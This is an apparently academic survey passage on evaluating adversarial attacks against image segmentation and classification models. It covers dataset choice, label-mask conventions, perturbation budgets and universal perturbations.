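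Modern networks need more than VOC's 1,464 training images, so most researchers add the Semantic Boundaries Dataset (SBD), which Bharath Hariharan and colleagues published in 2011. It outlines objects from the same 20 classes in 11,355 VOC photographs. Combining the two datasets and removing VOC's validation images leaves 10,582 training images. Both *SegPGD* and *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* use this number. One paper that reports training "on VOC" may therefore have used about seven times as many images as another.

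Croce and colleagues trained their robust VOC models on 8,498 images, the same number as in SBD's training split. Some images in that split are also in VOC's validation set. Anyone who trains on the split needs to remove them first, or the model will be tested on images it was trained on.

### Cityscapes

Cityscapes contains street scenes recorded from a car in 50 cities, in several seasons. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) describes fine labels for 5,000 images and coarse labels, made of rough polygons, for another 20,000. Attack papers normally use the fine labels. *Semantic Scene Segmentation for Robotics* (2024) and the TensorFlow dataset catalogue both give the split of the 5,000 finely labelled images as 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing.

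The fine labels are consistent. When two annotators separately labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 98% of the pixels, excluding those either had marked as unclear. Careless labels therefore do not explain a large drop in pixel accuracy under attack.

Cityscapes' annotators used 30 classes, but the benchmark scores only 19. The *Dataset Overview* lists the other eleven. Three are catch-all categories, and eight are ordinary classes, such as bridges, tunnels, parking areas and caravans. The benchmark leaves out classes that are too rare. An attack that makes a model misclassify a bridge therefore has no effect on the score.

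The scenes are also fairly alike. *Sequential image processing methods for improving semantic video segmentation algorithms* (2019) points out that they show inner cities, mainly in Germany and neighbouring countries, so a model trained on them may do worse on motorways, on country roads or elsewhere in the world. The 500 validation images come from only three cities: Frankfurt, Lindau and Münster.

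### ADE20K

Bolei Zhou and colleagues at MIT built ADE20K to cover nearly every kind of scene, from bedrooms to mountains. A single expert annotator outlined the objects and named thousands of types. The benchmark version keeps the 150 classes that cover the most pixels, including objects such as beds and cars, and surfaces and regions such as walls, grass and sky. Most of what is background in VOC has its own class in ADE20K.

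*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* gives the benchmark's size as 20,210 training, 2,000 validation and 3,000 test images. A later release of the full dataset has 25,574 training images and thousands of classes, so papers that use the 150-class benchmark should specify that version.

### CamVid, COCO-Stuff and ACDC

CamVid has about 700 labelled frames from videos filmed on drives around Cambridge. According to *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Architectures for Semantic Segmentation on 2D images*, Cityscapes overshadows it mainly because CamVid is small. CamVid is still useful for testing code quickly and for attacks that have to keep working from one video frame to the next.

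COCO-Stuff is larger, with pixel labels for about 164,000 photographs. ACDC shows streets like those in Cityscapes, but in fog, rain or snow, or at night. It uses the same 19 classes, so researchers can test a Cityscapes model on it without retraining, for example to check whether one that resists attacks also copes with these conditions.

### How a label mask stores classes

A label mask is an image file the same size as the photograph, in which each pixel's value is a class number. A mask full of 0s and 15s would look almost black if displayed directly, so VOC uses palette images, which include a table that gives each number a display colour.

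The table follows a rule, applied by a script on Hugging Face, that spreads the binary digits of the class number over red, green and blue. Person is class 15, or 1111 in binary. The last three digits each add 128 to a different colour and the first adds 64 to red, so people appear in dusty pink (192, 128, 128). Cars, class 7, appear in mid-grey (128, 128, 128).

A program can read a mask's labels as either class numbers or colours. Dive into Deep Learning's *Semantic Segmentation and the Dataset*, a programming tutorial, loads the colours and relies on each one standing for one class. A program that changes the colours first can misread the labels. For example, converting the mask to greyscale turns every person pixel into 147, which is not a VOC class.

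Resizing can also damage a mask. Most resizing methods average neighbouring pixels, which works for photographs but not for class numbers. Averaging background (0) and motorbike (14) gives 7, the number for car, so a motorbike would get a thin outline labelled "car". Nearest-neighbour resizing avoids this because it only copies existing values.

### Ignored pixels and VOC's object borders

Masks also need a value for pixels that should be ignored. VOC uses 255, but ChainerCV, a computer-vision library, changes this to −1 when it loads VOC labels. The cross-entropy function in PyTorch, a deep-learning library, skips −100 unless the programmer chooses another value. If the programmer doesn't set it to skip 255, VOC's ignored pixels cause an error because VOC has far fewer classes. Replacing 255 with 0 stops the error but labels every ignored pixel as background.

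In VOC, many ignored pixels lie along the edges of objects. Tracing exact outlines would have taken the annotators too long, so they left a border five pixels wide that may contain either object or background. Everingham and Winn write in their documentation that the label 255 also covers objects that are ambiguous or mostly hidden, and things too small to outline, such as people in a crowd.

The border affects small objects most. If two pixels of its five-pixel width lie inside the object's true outline, a 20 × 20 pixel object loses 144 of its 400 pixels from the score, or 36%, while a 200 × 200 pixel object loses only 4%. An attack that changes predictions only at the edges of small objects would barely change a VOC score, but it would lower a Cityscapes score, because Cityscapes labels objects up to their edges.

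SBD's masks lack these borders, and the University of Waikato offers a conversion of VOC without borders or ignored pixels. Scores on either version are not comparable with official scores. Some researchers also leave the background class out of the score, which changes the result.

An attacker can still change the colour of a pixel whose label is ignored. Because a segmentation network classifies each pixel partly from the pixels around it, this change can alter the predictions for nearby pixels.

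### Cityscapes' two sets of numbers

Cityscapes' original label numbers run from 0 to 33, with −1 for licence plates. A network with 19 outputs needs the numbers 0 to 18, so researchers renumber the 19 scored classes with these "training IDs" and set everything else to 255. For example, road changes from 7 to 0 and car from 26 to 13.

The user akhaliq has posted a copy of Cityscapes' conversion script on Hugging Face. According to its comments, the training IDs are only a suggestion, but researchers must use the original IDs in any results they submit. *Source code for mmseg.datasets.cityscapes*, from the widely used segmentation library MMSegmentation, reads masks that already contain training IDs and converts the model's predictions back to the original IDs for submission.

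The order of the conversion can matter if a program overwrites the mask as it goes. If it replaces the numbers one at a time, from the highest down, person changes from 24 to 11. But 11 is the original number for building, so a later step changes it to 2, and every pedestrian is labeled as building. Reading the original numbers from an unchanged copy of the mask prevents this.

### ADE20K's shift by one

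In ADE20K's benchmark masks, the classes are numbered 1 to 150, and 0 means that a pixel belongs to none of them. A model's 150 outputs are numbered 0 to 149, so the loading program subtracts 1 from every label. For example, wall changes from 1 to 0 and person from 13 to 12.

Subtracting 1 from the labels changes the unlabelled pixels, which are stored as 0. In an unsigned one-byte format, which cannot hold negative numbers, 0 minus 1 wraps round to 255, the value that the loss function usually ignores. If the program stores labels in a format that allows negative numbers, the result is −1, and the programmer has to change it to the value the loss function ignores.

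Croce and colleagues trained their ADE20K models with an extra background class, making 151 outputs, so models of this kind can use the label file's numbers unchanged. Applying ADE20K's shift to VOC is always a mistake, because it turns the background into ignored pixels and moves every object class down by one.

### One strip of pixels in three systems

Imagine a strip of seven pixels from a street photograph. The table gives the value of each pixel under each convention.

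| What the pixel shows | VOC mask | Cityscapes, original | Cityscapes, training | ADE20K mask | ADE20K, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 0 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Bridge | 0 | 15 | 255 | 62 | 61 |
| Edge of a person | 255 | 24 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Middle of the person | 15 | 24 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Car | 7 | 26 | 13 | 21 | 20 |
| Road | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Something too unclear to name | 255 | 0 | 255 | 0 | 255 |

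VOC and Cityscapes each score five of the seven pixels, but not the same five. ADE20K scores six.

If an attack makes a model mistake a bridge for sky, the ADE20K score falls, but the Cityscapes score does not change because that benchmark excludes bridge pixels from scoring. A VOC model cannot make this mistake because VOC labels both bridge and sky as background. To cause an error on the bridge pixels, the attacker has to make the model predict one of the 20 object classes, such as boat.

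Reading the wrong column can make a perfect model appear to fail. For the five scored pixels in the strip, a perfect Cityscapes model predicts 2, 11, 11, 13 and 0, while the original mask contains 11, 24, 24, 26 and 7. The values differ at every pixel, so the model appears to have 0% pixel accuracy before any attack. A perfect ADE20K model also scores zero if the program omits the label shift.

As with classifiers, testing the model on unaltered images before attacking it exposes both errors, though a mishandled ignore value is harder to spot. If a program reads the two 255s in the VOC column as background, and a perfect model answers "person" at the person's edge and "car" for the unclear object, the model's measured pixel accuracy falls from 100% to 71%. Ignored pixels make up a much smaller share of a full-size image, so the score might drop by only a few points and the model would look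 slightly weak.

### Why attack papers use the validation images

All three datasets have test images whose labels are not public. Entrants in the VOC and Cityscapes benchmarks send their predictions to a server, which compares them with the hidden labels. As with ImageNet, the labels are hidden to stop people from tuning to the test set. Everingham and colleagues also accepted only one entry per method and advised entrants to tune on the validation images and run the finished method on the test images only once.

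This system is poorly suited to attack research. PGD raises the loss on the true label, so an attacker needs a label for every pixel. The attacker can use the model's own predictions as labels, but these include the model's errors. The researcher would also have to submit a separate set of predictions for every model, attack and budget. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* alone reports 2,052 evaluations of segmentation models. The server receives only predictions, so its operators could not check that the perturbations stayed within the budget.

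Stronger tests need even more information from the labels. Croce and colleagues combined three attacks into one test, SEA (Segmentation Ensemble Attack). For each image, SEA chooses which of the three attacked versions to count. Because mIoU depends on all the images together, SEA starts with the single most damaging attack and then goes through the images in random order, switching an image to another attack whenever this lowers the overall mIoU. It usually finishes after five to ten rounds. SEA requires the number of correct and incorrect pixels in each class for every attacked image, which a server that returns only final scores doesn't provide.

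Attack papers therefore report results on the validation images, which leaves no standard set for tuning. As with Tiny ImageNet, tuning a defence on the same images used to evaluate it inflates its results.

Tuning an attack on the validation images does less harm. If a researcher tries ten step sizes and keeps the most damaging one, the perturbations are still real and within the budget, so the result is a valid upper bound on the model's robustness. But comparing the attack with older ones is unfair unless they get a similar search. Croce and colleagues searched for good step sizes for the two rival attacks they tested. One of their own attacks gives more weight to rare classes, and they based the weights on pixel counts from the training images to avoid using information from the test data.

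The solution is again to tune on part of the training set. With Cityscapes, that part should be one or more whole cities, because pictures from the same streets look very similar.

### Object size and rare classes

Flickr users usually photograph a particular subject, so the objects in VOC images are often large and easy to see, but background still covers roughly three-quarters of the pixels. A model that labels every pixel as background would have about 75% pixel accuracy under any attack, but an mIoU of only 3.6%.

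Rare classes count as much as common ones in mIoU. People appear in 445 of VOC's 1,449 validation images and sheep in only 57, but each class contributes one twenty-first of the score. If an attack reduces the IoU for sheep from 80% to zero and affects nothing else, mIoU falls by 3.8 percentage points, so a few dozen images can account for a difference of that size between two attacks.

Cityscapes has a much wider range of object sizes than VOC. A nearby truck can fill a large part of the frame, while a distant traffic light covers a few dozen pixels. Its classes are also less balanced than VOC's object classes. Road accounts for more than a third of the labelled pixels and motorcycles for about a thousandth. An attacker could erase every motorcycle with almost no effect on pixel accuracy, but mIoU would fall by up to 5.3 points because it weights all 19 classes equally.

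In ADE20K, each class accounts for at most two-thirds of a percentage point of mIoU, and many classes are rare. Models tend to score low on the dataset even without an attack. One of Croce and colleagues' robust models labelled 70.5% of pixels correctly in unaltered ADE20K images, but its mIoU was 31.7%, compared with 75.9% for the VOC model with the same design. A low starting score leaves little room to compare attacks. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the ADE20K model's mIoU ranged from 4.9% to 9.9% across the attacks they tried, while the VOC model's ranged from 34.6% to 47.3%.

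### Memory and computing time

The computing resources an attack needs depend on the number of pixels and the number of classes. The table uses an example VOC image from the official documentation, a full Cityscapes image, and the 512 × 512 crop that Croce and colleagues used for ADE20K. It assumes four bytes for each class score.

| | VOC | Cityscapes | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size | 500 × 334 | 2048 × 1024 | 512 × 512 |
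| Pixels per image | 167,000 | 2.10 million | 262,144 |
| Scores per pixel | 21 | 19 | 150 |
| Memory for one image's scores | 14 MB | 159 MB | 157 MB |
| Pixels in the whole validation set | 242 million | 1.05 billion | 524 million |

An ADE20K crop has one-eighth as many pixels as a Cityscapes image, but its scores need almost as much memory because there are 150 for every pixel. Cityscapes still needs the most memory of the three datasets, because the network's intermediate results usually take up far more memory than the scores. Most experiments in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* needed only a single graphics card with 40 GB of memory, but some of the larger models needed 80 GB.

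Attacks multiply this computation. SEA runs 300 steps for each of its three attacks, or 900 steps per image. On VOC's validation set, that sends about 218 billion pixels forward and backward through the model. Cityscapes has only a third as many images, but at full size they bring the total to about 944 billion pixels.

### Matching the dataset to the question

VOC is the best of the three datasets for developing a new attack or defence, because it takes the least compute and has many published results for comparison. It suits questions about objects, such as whether an attack can make a model miss a dog or see a chair in an empty room. It is a poor choice for studying how attacks affect a whole scene, because it labels road, grass and sky all as background.

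Cityscapes suits research on driving, where some errors are much more dangerous than others. Labelling a pedestrian as road could lead to a collision, while confusing a wall with a fence probably wouldn't. Some backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger during training, aim to cause this kind of dangerous error. Brosch and Maag (2026), in *RePAIR*, give the example of a vehicle that a model relabels as road. Driving studies should report the IoU of pedestrians, riders and vehicles separately, because mIoU gives the wall class the same weight as the person class.

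ADE20K is the right dataset for testing a claim that a method works on many classes and kinds of scene. It is also the only one of the three with detailed labels for indoor spaces. A home robot, for instance, has to tell floor from stairs, and VOC labels both as background. Because mIoU on ADE20K falls close to zero so quickly under attack, a researcher will learn more from testing several small perturbation budgets than from testing one large one.

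## Setting the image size and the perturbation budget

After choosing a dataset, a researcher sets the image size and the perturbation budget, which limits how far an attacker may change each image. Most papers copy both settings from earlier work, which keeps results comparable. The usual budgets differ widely between datasets, and the largest are for MNIST and for transfer attacks, which an attacker builds on a surrogate model and then tries on the target.

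| Images | Norm | Budget, 0–1 scale | Budget in brightness steps, 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | about 2.3 per value if spread evenly |
| ImageNet, white-box attacks | ℓ∞ | 0.016 | 4 |
| ImageNet, many transfer attacks | ℓ∞ | 0.063 | 16 |
| Segmentation datasets | ℓ∞ | 0.008 to 0.047 | 2 to 12 |

### Where the budgets come from

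The ℓ∞ budgets for MNIST and CIFAR-10 follow Mądry and colleagues, who trained and tested their networks at 0.3 and 8/255. They wanted the allowed changes to reflect how similar two images look to a person, but they don't justify either number in the main text of their paper. A change of 0.3 covers a digit in easy-to-see grey smudges, although a person can usually still read it. A change of 8/255 is hard to notice in most photographs.

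Croce and colleagues took all of RobustBench's budgets, including the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, from earlier papers. They reasoned that a change within the budget should leave the image's true label the same. A change can meet this criterion even if people can see it. Researchers have since found that some CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 no longer show their labelled class.

Researchers mostly choose the ImageNet perturbation budget by habit. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, call 4/255 the standard radius and add that larger changes might still be imperceptible. Transfer attacks often use 16/255. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also used this budget for its ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, and it probably goes back to a 2017 competition where the maximum change to each pixel value ranged from 4/255 to 16/255. Changes of 16/255 are often visible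 as a faint texture in smooth areas such as sky.

Segmentation researchers took their perturbation budgets from classification. Croce and colleagues trained their segmentation models at 4/255 because robust ImageNet classifiers use it, then tested them at 4, 8 and 12/255. They also tested an older defence, which failed even at 2/255.

### Mixing up 0–255 and 0–1

Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but most attack programs divide these values by 255. Papers use both scales, sometimes in the same article. For example, Mądry and colleagues give the budget as 0.3 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10. A program that mixes the scales makes the budget 255 times too large or too small.

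If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and ε is 8, the budget doesn't limit the attack, because no value can change by more than 1. The attacker can replace the whole image, so every model scores about 0%. If pixel values range from 0 to 255 and ε is 8/255, no value can change by more than about 0.03 of a brightness step, so robust accuracy almost equals clean accuracy, even for a model with no defence.

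The step size can be wrong even when ε is right, and this mistake is harder to notice. The CIFAR-10 attack of Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8. If a programmer keeps the images on the 0–255 scale but enters the step size as 2/255, seven steps move a value by at most 0.055. The model then looks robust, and raising ε from 8 to 16 barely lowers its score. If the images run from 0 to 1 and the step size is 2, every step moves each value to one edge of its allowed range. PGD can no longer make small corrections, so the attack is weaker than it should be.

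### Applying the budget after normalisation

For most networks, the program first subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides the result by a standard deviation. *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) lists the usual ImageNet standard deviations as 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue.

An attack that adds 4/255 to the normalised values changes the picture much less than intended, because undoing the normalisation multiplies the change by each channel's standard deviation. A red value, for example, moves by 4 × 0.229 = 0.92 brightness steps instead of 4. To allow the full budget, the programmer has to divide ε by each channel's standard deviation, which gives about 0.069 for red and 0.070 for green and blue.

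The table shows how these mistakes would change the accuracy measured for one of Singh and colleagues' ImageNet models, which has 75.9% clean accuracy and 56.1% robust accuracy at 4/255. The 72% figure is interpolated between their results at 0 and 2/255, and the 30% limit comes from their result at 8/255.

| Setting | Real budget in brightness steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 56.1% |
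| ε = 4 on images from 0 to 1 | no limit | about 0% |
| ε = 4/255 on images from 0 to 255 | 0.016 | about 76% |
| ε = 4/255 after normalisation | 0.9 | about 72% |
| ε divided by the standard deviation, but applied before normalisation | about 18 | below 30% |

The error that produces 72% is the most dangerous because the result looks like an excellent defence. Most researchers would check their code if they got 0% or 76%.

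Some programs standardise each image by its own mean and standard deviation, as Mądry and colleagues did for CIFAR-10. If the perturbation budget is applied after this step, its size in the original pixel values varies from image to image. With ε = 8/255, an attacker could change each pixel value by at most 0.8/255 in a foggy image with a standard deviation of 0.1, and by at most 2.4/255 in a high-contrast image with a standard deviation of 0.3.

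Another error is to clip normalised values to the range 0 to 1. Valid red values run from about −2.12 to 2.25 after normalisation, so this clipping raises every red value below the mean to the mean and lowers the brightest values to 1. These changes far exceed the budget, so accuracy falls even when ε is 0. The simplest protection against all these errors is to make normalisation the first layer of the model, so that the attack only handles pixel values from 0 to 1.

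### Rounding to 8 bits

PGD produces fractional pixel values, but an ordinary image file stores brightness in whole steps, so saving an attacked image rounds the perturbation. If the original values and the budget are both whole numbers of steps, rounding to the nearest step cannot push the perturbation over the budget. Resizing a photograph creates fractional values, so it is safer to round the resized image before attacking it.

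Some budgets are not whole numbers of steps. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tests attacks on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or 12.75 steps. A change of that size rounds to 13 steps, which slightly exceeds the budget, so a strict check of the saved files would reject the image. Rounding down to 12 steps keeps the change within the budget but makes the attack a little weaker.

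Very small perturbations can disappear when an image is saved as an 8-bit file. When Croce and colleagues attacked an ordinary VOC model with a budget of 0.25/255, its pixel accuracy fell from 93.4% to 70.0%. That budget changes each value by at most a quarter of an 8-bit step, so if the original pixels were whole numbers, rounding the attacked images to save them would restore the originals exactly, and accuracy would return to 93.4%. The experiment shows how fragile the model is, but nobody could deliver that attack in an 8-bit file.

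Saving attacked images as JPEGs causes a further problem because the format discards fine detail. Pan and Zufelt tested JPEG compression as a defence, so a researcher who saves images this way applies that defence unintentionally. Saving them as PNGs avoids this.

The best way to check that a perturbation is within its budget is to measure it in the stored file. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), which studies how to trace generated images to the model that made them, does this at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. It saves every attacked image as an 8-bit PNG and calculates all scores from those files. All 6,400 stored images were within their budgets.

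### The same budget at different image sizes

An ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, so a larger image gives the attacker more values to change by the same amount. If an attacker changes all d values by ε, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is ε × √d. At ε = 8/255, the maximum ℓ2 length is 0.0314 × √3,072 = 1.74 for a CIFAR image and 0.0314 × √150,528 = 12.2 for an ImageNet crop.

An ℓ2 budget has the opposite problem. It limits the total, so each value gets a smaller share in a larger image.

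| Image | Number of values | Longest ℓ2 change at ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly, in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 | 784 | 0.88 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR, 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet crop, 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.33 |
| ADE20K crop, 512 × 512 × 3 | 786,432 | 27.8 | 0.14 |
| Cityscapes, 2048 × 1024 × 3 | 6,291,456 | 78.7 | 0.05 |

RobustBench allows a smaller change to each pixel value on ImageNet (4/255) than on CIFAR (8/255), but an ImageNet crop has so many more pixels that the total change can still be larger. Its maximum L2 norm is 6.1, which is 3.5 times the maximum for a CIFAR image.

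A longer perturbation is not always more damaging. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) shows this with imaginary images whose values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the class depends only on whether one value is above 0.5, the attacker succeeds only when that value is within ε of 0.5, which is true for a fraction 2ε of the images. At ε = 8/255, that is 6.3% of the images, whatever their size.

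Now suppose the class depends on whether the average of all the values is above 0.5. The average of many random numbers is nearly always close to 0.5, and the attacker can shift it by ε by moving every value by ε in the same direction. Ding and colleagues prove that the share of images open to attack is at least 1 − 1/(4dε²), where d is the number of values in the image. At 8/255, that is 92% for images the size of CIFAR's and 99.8% for images the size of an ImageNet crop. These percentages do not apply to photographs, which are not random noise, but many small changes can add up in the same way when a model combines evidence from the whole image.

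Researchers handle image size differently when they use ℓ2 budgets. Singh and colleagues used a budget of 2 at 224 × 224 and raised it in proportion to image width, which keeps the average change per value constant. By that rule, CIFAR-10's budget of 0.5 would become 3.5 at 224 × 224. They point out that a larger total budget also lets the attacker alter a few pixels more heavily, so scaling is not neutral either.

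*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* instead divides the ℓ2 length by √d and limits the result to √0.001, or about 0.0316. This is almost exactly 8/255, so the budget is about the ℓ2 length of the largest change allowed under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. For a CIFAR image, the limit before dividing by √d is 1.75, more than three times RobustBench's 0.5, so two papers can both report "ℓ2 robustness" but allow attacks of very different sizes.

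The ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, raises the same issue. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) attacks ordinary models with budgets of 2 and 4 on CIFAR and 10 and 20 on ImageNet. The ImageNet budgets are five times as large, but a 224 × 224 crop has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR image, so the average budget per value is about a tenth of CIFAR's.

### What happens when the test resolution changes

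Singh and colleagues measured the effect of resolution on ImageNet models they had trained only on 224 × 224 images. A larger image shows more detail and often raises clean accuracy, but it also gives an ℓ∞ attacker more values to change, so they could not predict the net effect. The table gives the accuracy of their ConvNeXt-B model, a large convolutional network with a modified first stage.

| Budget | 192 | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 |
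|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

With a budget of 4/255, the extra detail outweighed the attacker's advantage at all three larger sizes, but with 8/255 it did so only at 256. The model's clean accuracy was higher at 320 than at 224, but its accuracy under an 8/255 attack was lower. All eight models for which Singh and colleagues report a best test size scored highest at 256 or 288. When they tested ℓ2 attacks and increased the budget with image size, the gains from higher resolution were marginal.

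The RobustBench leaderboard uses a perturbation budget of 4/255 for every ImageNet model, whatever its input size. Croce and colleagues treat resolution as a design choice, like the network architecture, and accept that this makes attacks on different models not fully comparable. Increasing ConvNeXt-B's input size from 224 to 256 pixels raised its robust accuracy by 1.2 percentage points without retraining. The four most robust models that Singh and colleagues compare at 224 pixels are less than half a point apart, so a change in image size could easily reorder them.

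Pan and Zufelt got different results when they trained undefended models at several image sizes. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, models trained on 14 × 14 images were the most robust, with one exception. On CIFAR-100, the original 32 × 32 images did better than versions at half or double the size. Enlarging a CIFAR image adds pixels but no detail, whereas most ImageNet photographs have more detail than a 224 × 224 crop keeps. This probably explains why larger images helped only in the ImageNet study by Singh and colleagues. Pan and Zufelt's own ImageNet models fell to between 0% and 3.1% accuracy under attack at every size, too low to compare the sizes.

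A researcher can fix the attack's success rate instead of choosing one perturbation budget for all image sizes. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds, at each resolution, the smallest distortion that fools a model on 90% of images, then compares those distortions.

A paper also has to state the image size at which the attacker makes the change. If the attacker alters a full-size photograph and the program then shrinks it, neighbouring changes of +8 and −8 average to zero. The same ℓ∞ budget usually does more damage when the attacker applies it after resizing, as RobustBench does.

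### One segmentation recipe at three budgets

Croce and colleagues trained one UPerNet segmentation network on VOC and another on ADE20K, both using ConvNeXt-T, a small image classifier, to extract features. Both models started from a classifier that was already robust on ImageNet and were trained against five PGD steps at 4/255, for 50 epochs on VOC and 128 on ADE20K. The scores below are for SEA, the researchers' combination of three attacks.

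| Budget | VOC pixel accuracy | VOC mIoU | ADE20K pixel accuracy | ADE20K mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 75.9% | 70.5% | 31.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.6% | 64.9% | 55.5% | 17.2% |
| 8/255 | 71.7% | 34.6% | 26.4% | 4.9% |
| 12/255 | 28.1% | 5.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

At 4/255, the VOC model seems almost unaffected, keeping 96% of its original pixel accuracy. It keeps 77% at 8/255 and 30% at 12/255. The ADE20K model keeps 79%, 37% and 4% at the same budgets. It loses the most accuracy between 4 and 8/255, while the VOC model loses the most between 8 and 12/255.

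The difference in pixel accuracy between VOC and ADE20K therefore depends on the budget. It is 33 points at 4/255, 45 at 8/255 and 25 at 12/255. It narrows at 12/255 only because accuracy on ADE20K is already near zero and can't fall much further. Even 71.7% on VOC is lower than the score for predicting background at every pixel.

### Plotting accuracy against the budget

Two models can be equally accurate at one perturbation budget and differ greatly at a larger one. Croce and colleagues trained one VOC model from an ordinary ImageNet classifier, using five PGD steps, and another from a robust classifier, using two. Both labelled 86.7% of pixels correctly at 4/255, but at 8/255 the five-step model labelled 65.3% correctly and the two-step model 50.2%. The two-step model had the higher mIoU at 4/255 (60.8% against 59.0%) but the lower mIoU at 8/255 (21.0% against 28.2%).

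A model's score at its training budget can be especially misleading. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a budget of 0.3. It remained robust at every budget up to that value, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above it.

A curve can also expose a broken attack. Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. If the measured score rises, the attack at the larger budget has missed adversarial examples that the attack at the smaller budget found. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* reduces this risk by starting each attack from the solution at the next smaller budget.

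The score should also approach zero as the budget grows, unless the model gives the same answer to everything. Croce and colleagues confirmed this for their models and took it as a sign that the gradients were useful to an attacker. They then used larger budgets to strengthen SEA. Each of its attacks runs for 300 steps, with 90 at twice the final budget, 90 at one and a half times and 120 at the final budget. Each time the budget shrinks, the attack projects the perturbation back within the new limit.

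The right perturbation budgets for an accuracy curve depend on the model. Croce and colleagues' ordinary VOC model fell from 70.0% pixel accuracy at 0.25/255 to 31.1% at 0.5/255 and 4.9% at 1/255, so a test starting at 4/255 would miss the decline. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found that 8/255 defeats almost every ordinary segmentation model. Robust models need larger budgets, because at 1/255 their scores may be too close to rank.

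Curves also help a researcher decide which budget to train on. Singh and colleagues took ImageNet models trained at 4/255 and trained them for another 25 epochs at 8/255. For ConvNeXt-B, this raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 30.4% to 33.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.9% to 71.7%.

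## Choosing the images an attack is trained on

PGD computes a new perturbation for each test image, so it needs no training set. Other attacks are first trained on a dataset, and the choice of images affects how well they work.

Two of these are the universal perturbation, a single pattern applied to many images, and the transfer attack, which relies on a surrogate model that somebody has to train. A third uses a generator, a neural network that takes in an image and outputs an altered version.

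### Universal perturbations

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) fitted each pattern to 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class. Their program goes through the images in turn, skipping any for which the current pattern already changes the model's prediction. For each remaining image, it finds the smallest extra change that would alter the prediction, adds this to the pattern and projects the result back within the size limit. It repeats this pass until the pattern fools enough of the images. The method needs no true labels, because it counts any changed prediction as a success.

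With an ℓ∞ budget of 10 brightness steps, the pattern for GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, changed 80.8% of predictions on the 10,000 images used to fit it and 78.9% on the 50,000 validation images. The gap was under two percentage points for all six networks tested, so 10,000 images were enough to prevent serious overfitting.

Smaller sets still worked, but less well. With 500 images, fewer than one per class, the GoogLeNet pattern fooled the network on just over 30% of validation images. Akhtar and colleagues report about 50% with 2,000 images. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) describes a later method by Khrulkov and Oseledets that needed only 64 images.

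Some methods use no images and look for a pattern that strongly activates the network's internal layers. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019) lists a fooling rate of 47.1% for one such method on the classifier VGG-16, compared with 78.3% for the pattern fitted to ImageNet images. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) reports that data-free patterns also work against segmentation models.

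Making a universal pattern is harder in segmentation if the attacker wants a particular output. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) attacked FCN-8s, an early segmentation network, on Cityscapes images reduced to 1024 × 512 pixels. The pattern could again change pixel values by at most 10 brightness steps, and it had to make the network output the same street scene for every image. When the pattern was fitted to all 2,975 training images, the network gave the desired label to 92.7% of pixels in those images and 91.0% in the validation images.

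Metzen and colleagues trained a second pattern to erase pedestrians and leave everything else unchanged, using the 1,700 training images that contain pedestrians. It hid practically all pedestrian pixels in those images, compared with 92% in the validation images, where it preserved 86% of the other pixels.

This overfitting got worse with fewer images. Sets of 100 to 1,700 images all gave nearly perfect results on the images used for fitting, but results on new images improved with the size of the set. Testing only on the fitting images would have hidden this difference. A pattern for a 1024 × 512 colour image has almost 1.6 million adjustable values, so it can easily adapt to a small set. The researchers halved that number by repeating one 512 × 512 tile. Tiles smaller than this hid more pedestrians but damaged more of the background.

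The Cityscapes patterns also worked on CamVid without refitting, where the second one hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels. Changing the network weakened the attack more. When Metzen and colleagues added the fixed-scene pattern to images for PSPNet, another segmentation network, it still caused errors, lowering mIoU from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the network's output overlapped the attacker's chosen scene by only 9.5%.

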